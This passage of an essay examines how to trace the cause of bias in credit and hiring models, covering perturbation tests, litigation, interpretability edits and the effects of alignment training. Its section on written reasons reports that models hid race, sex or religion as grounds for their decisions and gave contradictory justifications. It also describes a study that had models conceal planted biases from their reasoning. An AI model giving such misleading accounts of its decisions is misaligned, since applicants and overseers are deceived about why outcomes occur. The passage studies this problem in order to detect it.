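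The cause matters again when a software supplier and its customer argue over who should pay. Chang (2026, *Algorithm as Agent*) notes that Mobley sued only the supplier. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that Title VII gives a liable employer no right to make others contribute. How the supplier and customer split the payment therefore usually depends on their contract or on state laws such as Colorado's, and someone has to establish whether the bias came from the supplier's model or the customer's settings.

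### Three systems with the same test results

Suppose three lenders' systems each score group B applicants 15 points lower than otherwise identical group A applicants. If the systems' scores match for every application, no number of perturbation tests can distinguish the systems.

| System | Where the 15 points come from | What would show it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | A line of code subtracts them from the model's score | The source code | Delete the line |
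| Trained model | It learned from the scores of loan officers who marked group B down | The training data and the officers' records | Correct the old scores, or train on repayment records |
| Prompted model | The lender's prompt asks a language model to favour people who fit its traditional customer base | The prompt, and reruns without that request | Rewrite the prompt |

A repair that works for one system can fail for another. Retraining the underlying model would leave the coded rule in place, because the program subtracts the points afterwards. Switching to another supplier's language model might not help if the new one responds to the prompt the same way.

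Deleting the group field may not fully repair the trained model. As the earlier postcode example showed, a model retrained without that field on the same old scores can pass the perturbation test with about half of the gap still in place.

The prompted model is a realistic case. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements. Both advertisements in a pair had the same title, but one welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The language about fit lowered the scores that small language models gave non-white candidates.

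In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a model's prompt and had the model keep them out of its written reasoning. Their automated test, which changes one feature of an application at a time, found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. But the test used only inputs and outputs, so it could not have shown that the prompt caused the biases. The researchers acknowledge that tracing the exact causal pathway takes more than black-box analysis.

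### Changing something other than the applicant

An examiner can still look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, but she has to change the prompt or the training data instead of the protected attribute. She needs the prompt and permission to edit it for the prompted model, and the training data and the means to retrain for the trained model.

Suppose the old scores came from ten branches. If retraining without one branch's records shrinks the deduction from 15 points to four, that branch is probably the main source. If every branch was equally biased, removing any one would change little. She should also retrain a few times with all the records, because the deduction may vary by chance from one training run to the next. Retraining takes little computing for a small credit model but usually far too much for a large language model.

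She may also have to separate the direct effect of group membership from effects that run through other inputs. Suppose a model deducts 15 points from everyone in group B and another 15 from residents of the earlier postcode, where 80% of group B's applicants and 10% of group A's live. If the groups are otherwise alike, the average gap between them is 25.5 points, of which 15 are direct and 10.5 come through the postcode. A perturbation test detects only the 15 direct points. If the lender removes those, about two-fifths of the gap remains.

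Documentation can reveal who made these choices and why, but it may leave out the choice that matters. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of FST, a DNA analysis program used in criminal cases. An audit of its source code found that the program excluded some weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation had not made this choice apparent, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure.

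### Evidence from inside language models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen 111 résumés, changing the names to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the models treated the groups almost equally.

Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from two points to 11. When Karvonen and Marks removed the obvious possible cause, phrases praising diversity from the careers page of Meta (one of the companies they used), the gaps stayed about the same size in the three commercial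 models they checked.

They had more success editing the models' internal representations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for text about white and black people, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. As the model read each résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

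v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is an activation, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If white-coded names average 8 on this scale and black-coded names average 2, the edit gives every applicant a 5. In all four open models it was applied to, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

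The edit also provides evidence about causes. In one experiment, the résumés were anonymous except for a line about an alumni group, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse alumni. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised a race direction derived from a separate dataset, which suggests the models were inferring race from the college. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* allege a similar inference, although here it helped the black candidates.

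The edit does not show how the bias arose. In the comments on *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, an online summary of the study, some readers suggested that developers had overcorrected during training. Others thought the models were predicting that companies like Meta would favour minorities. The summary's author acknowledged that they had not compared the edit with ordinary retraining.

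Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, provide better evidence about training. They compared ten models trained only to predict text with the versions their developers then trained to follow instructions and human preferences. This later training made the models' preference for women and black candidates about five times as strong and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across the instruction-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, black candidates 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less likely than others.

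In the safety training data of one open model, Olmo 3, text advocating equality for disabled people was 34% rarer than the equivalent text about gender and 40% rarer than the text about race. That could explain why disabled candidates fared worse. Retraining the model with more such text would test this directly, by showing whether disabled candidates still fare as badly.

### Hidden differences that don't reach the decision

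A model can also represent race internally without race affecting the outcome. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The model approved both groups at the same rate, although its activations differed between them. When they enlarged that difference and added it back into the model, nearly all the decisions changed in some conditions. They could not trace the difference to specific features of the model.

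In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) adapted Karvonen and Marks's hiring task and found an internal measure of how competent a model rates someone. Raising this measure in a small Gemma model increased its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and lowering it cut the rate to 25%. The smallest change they made was five times the natural difference between the groups, so the experiment shows what the measure can do when artificially shifted, not what it does in ordinary use. In a separate task, a user's race or sex shifted the measure even where race or sex barely affected the complexity of the model's answers.

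A court should not treat such a difference as discrimination by itself, because an applicant who would have received the same decision anyway has lost nothing. The difference is more useful as a warning to a company that plans to change its prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann found that rewording the prompt could make their model biased against black applicants, even when the new prompt contained no explicit instruction to be biased.

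### The reasons a model writes down

Reading a model's own account of its decision would be much easier, but these accounts are unreliable. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models whose decisions were biased and found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They then looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases.

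Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on résumés from the same study. Five favoured women and five favoured black-sounding names, by about three to five percentage points, in tests where the models rarely gave sex or race as a reason. In a loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem in one answer and acceptable in the other. A lender that copied such reasoning into a refusal letter could give the applicant a false reason without knowing it.

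Mentioning race in an answer doesn't prove that race influenced the decision. One race-related feature was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But in loan decisions, Grok's answers sometimes mentioned such facts only to describe them as irrelevant.

### Who should have to find the cause?

The best argument for requiring claimants to show only influence is that they can rarely afford to show more or get the access they would need. Cen and colleagues reviewed 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA analysis program, and found that courts had declined to order disclosure in 21. In May 2026, the *Mobley* court refused to compel production of two key categories of evidence that the plaintiffs wanted, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

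The amounts at stake may also be small. Divided equally among the more than 200 rejected applicants, iTutorGroup's settlement comes to less than $1,830 each, which would not pay an expert to investigate how a model was trained. The iTutorGroup applicant needed only a second application to show that her age had influenced the decision. If she had also had to prove what caused that influence, a company with poor records would have been safer from liability than one with good records.

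The opposing argument is that a company will correct only what the test measures. The results for disability fit this worry, since developers have paid far more attention to race and sex. So does the earlier finding that models favoured black-coded names but penalised African American dialect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found demographic bias in 18 models that read anonymised résumés containing subtle cultural markers. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce the bias.

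Both arguments can be right, because they concern different stages of a case. A claimant who has shown that race changed her outcome should not also have to find the faulty data. The company has the data, the prompt and the model, so it can usually find the cause more easily, and liability gives it a reason to look. Cen and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as supervised testing or internal test results, for a company that wants to keep its code secret.

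A court that orders a repair can check it by repeating the original test, trying other signals of race, and comparing approval rates between groups. If the lender with the trained model had only deleted the group field, comparing approval rates could still reveal the bias that its model had reproduced using postcodes.
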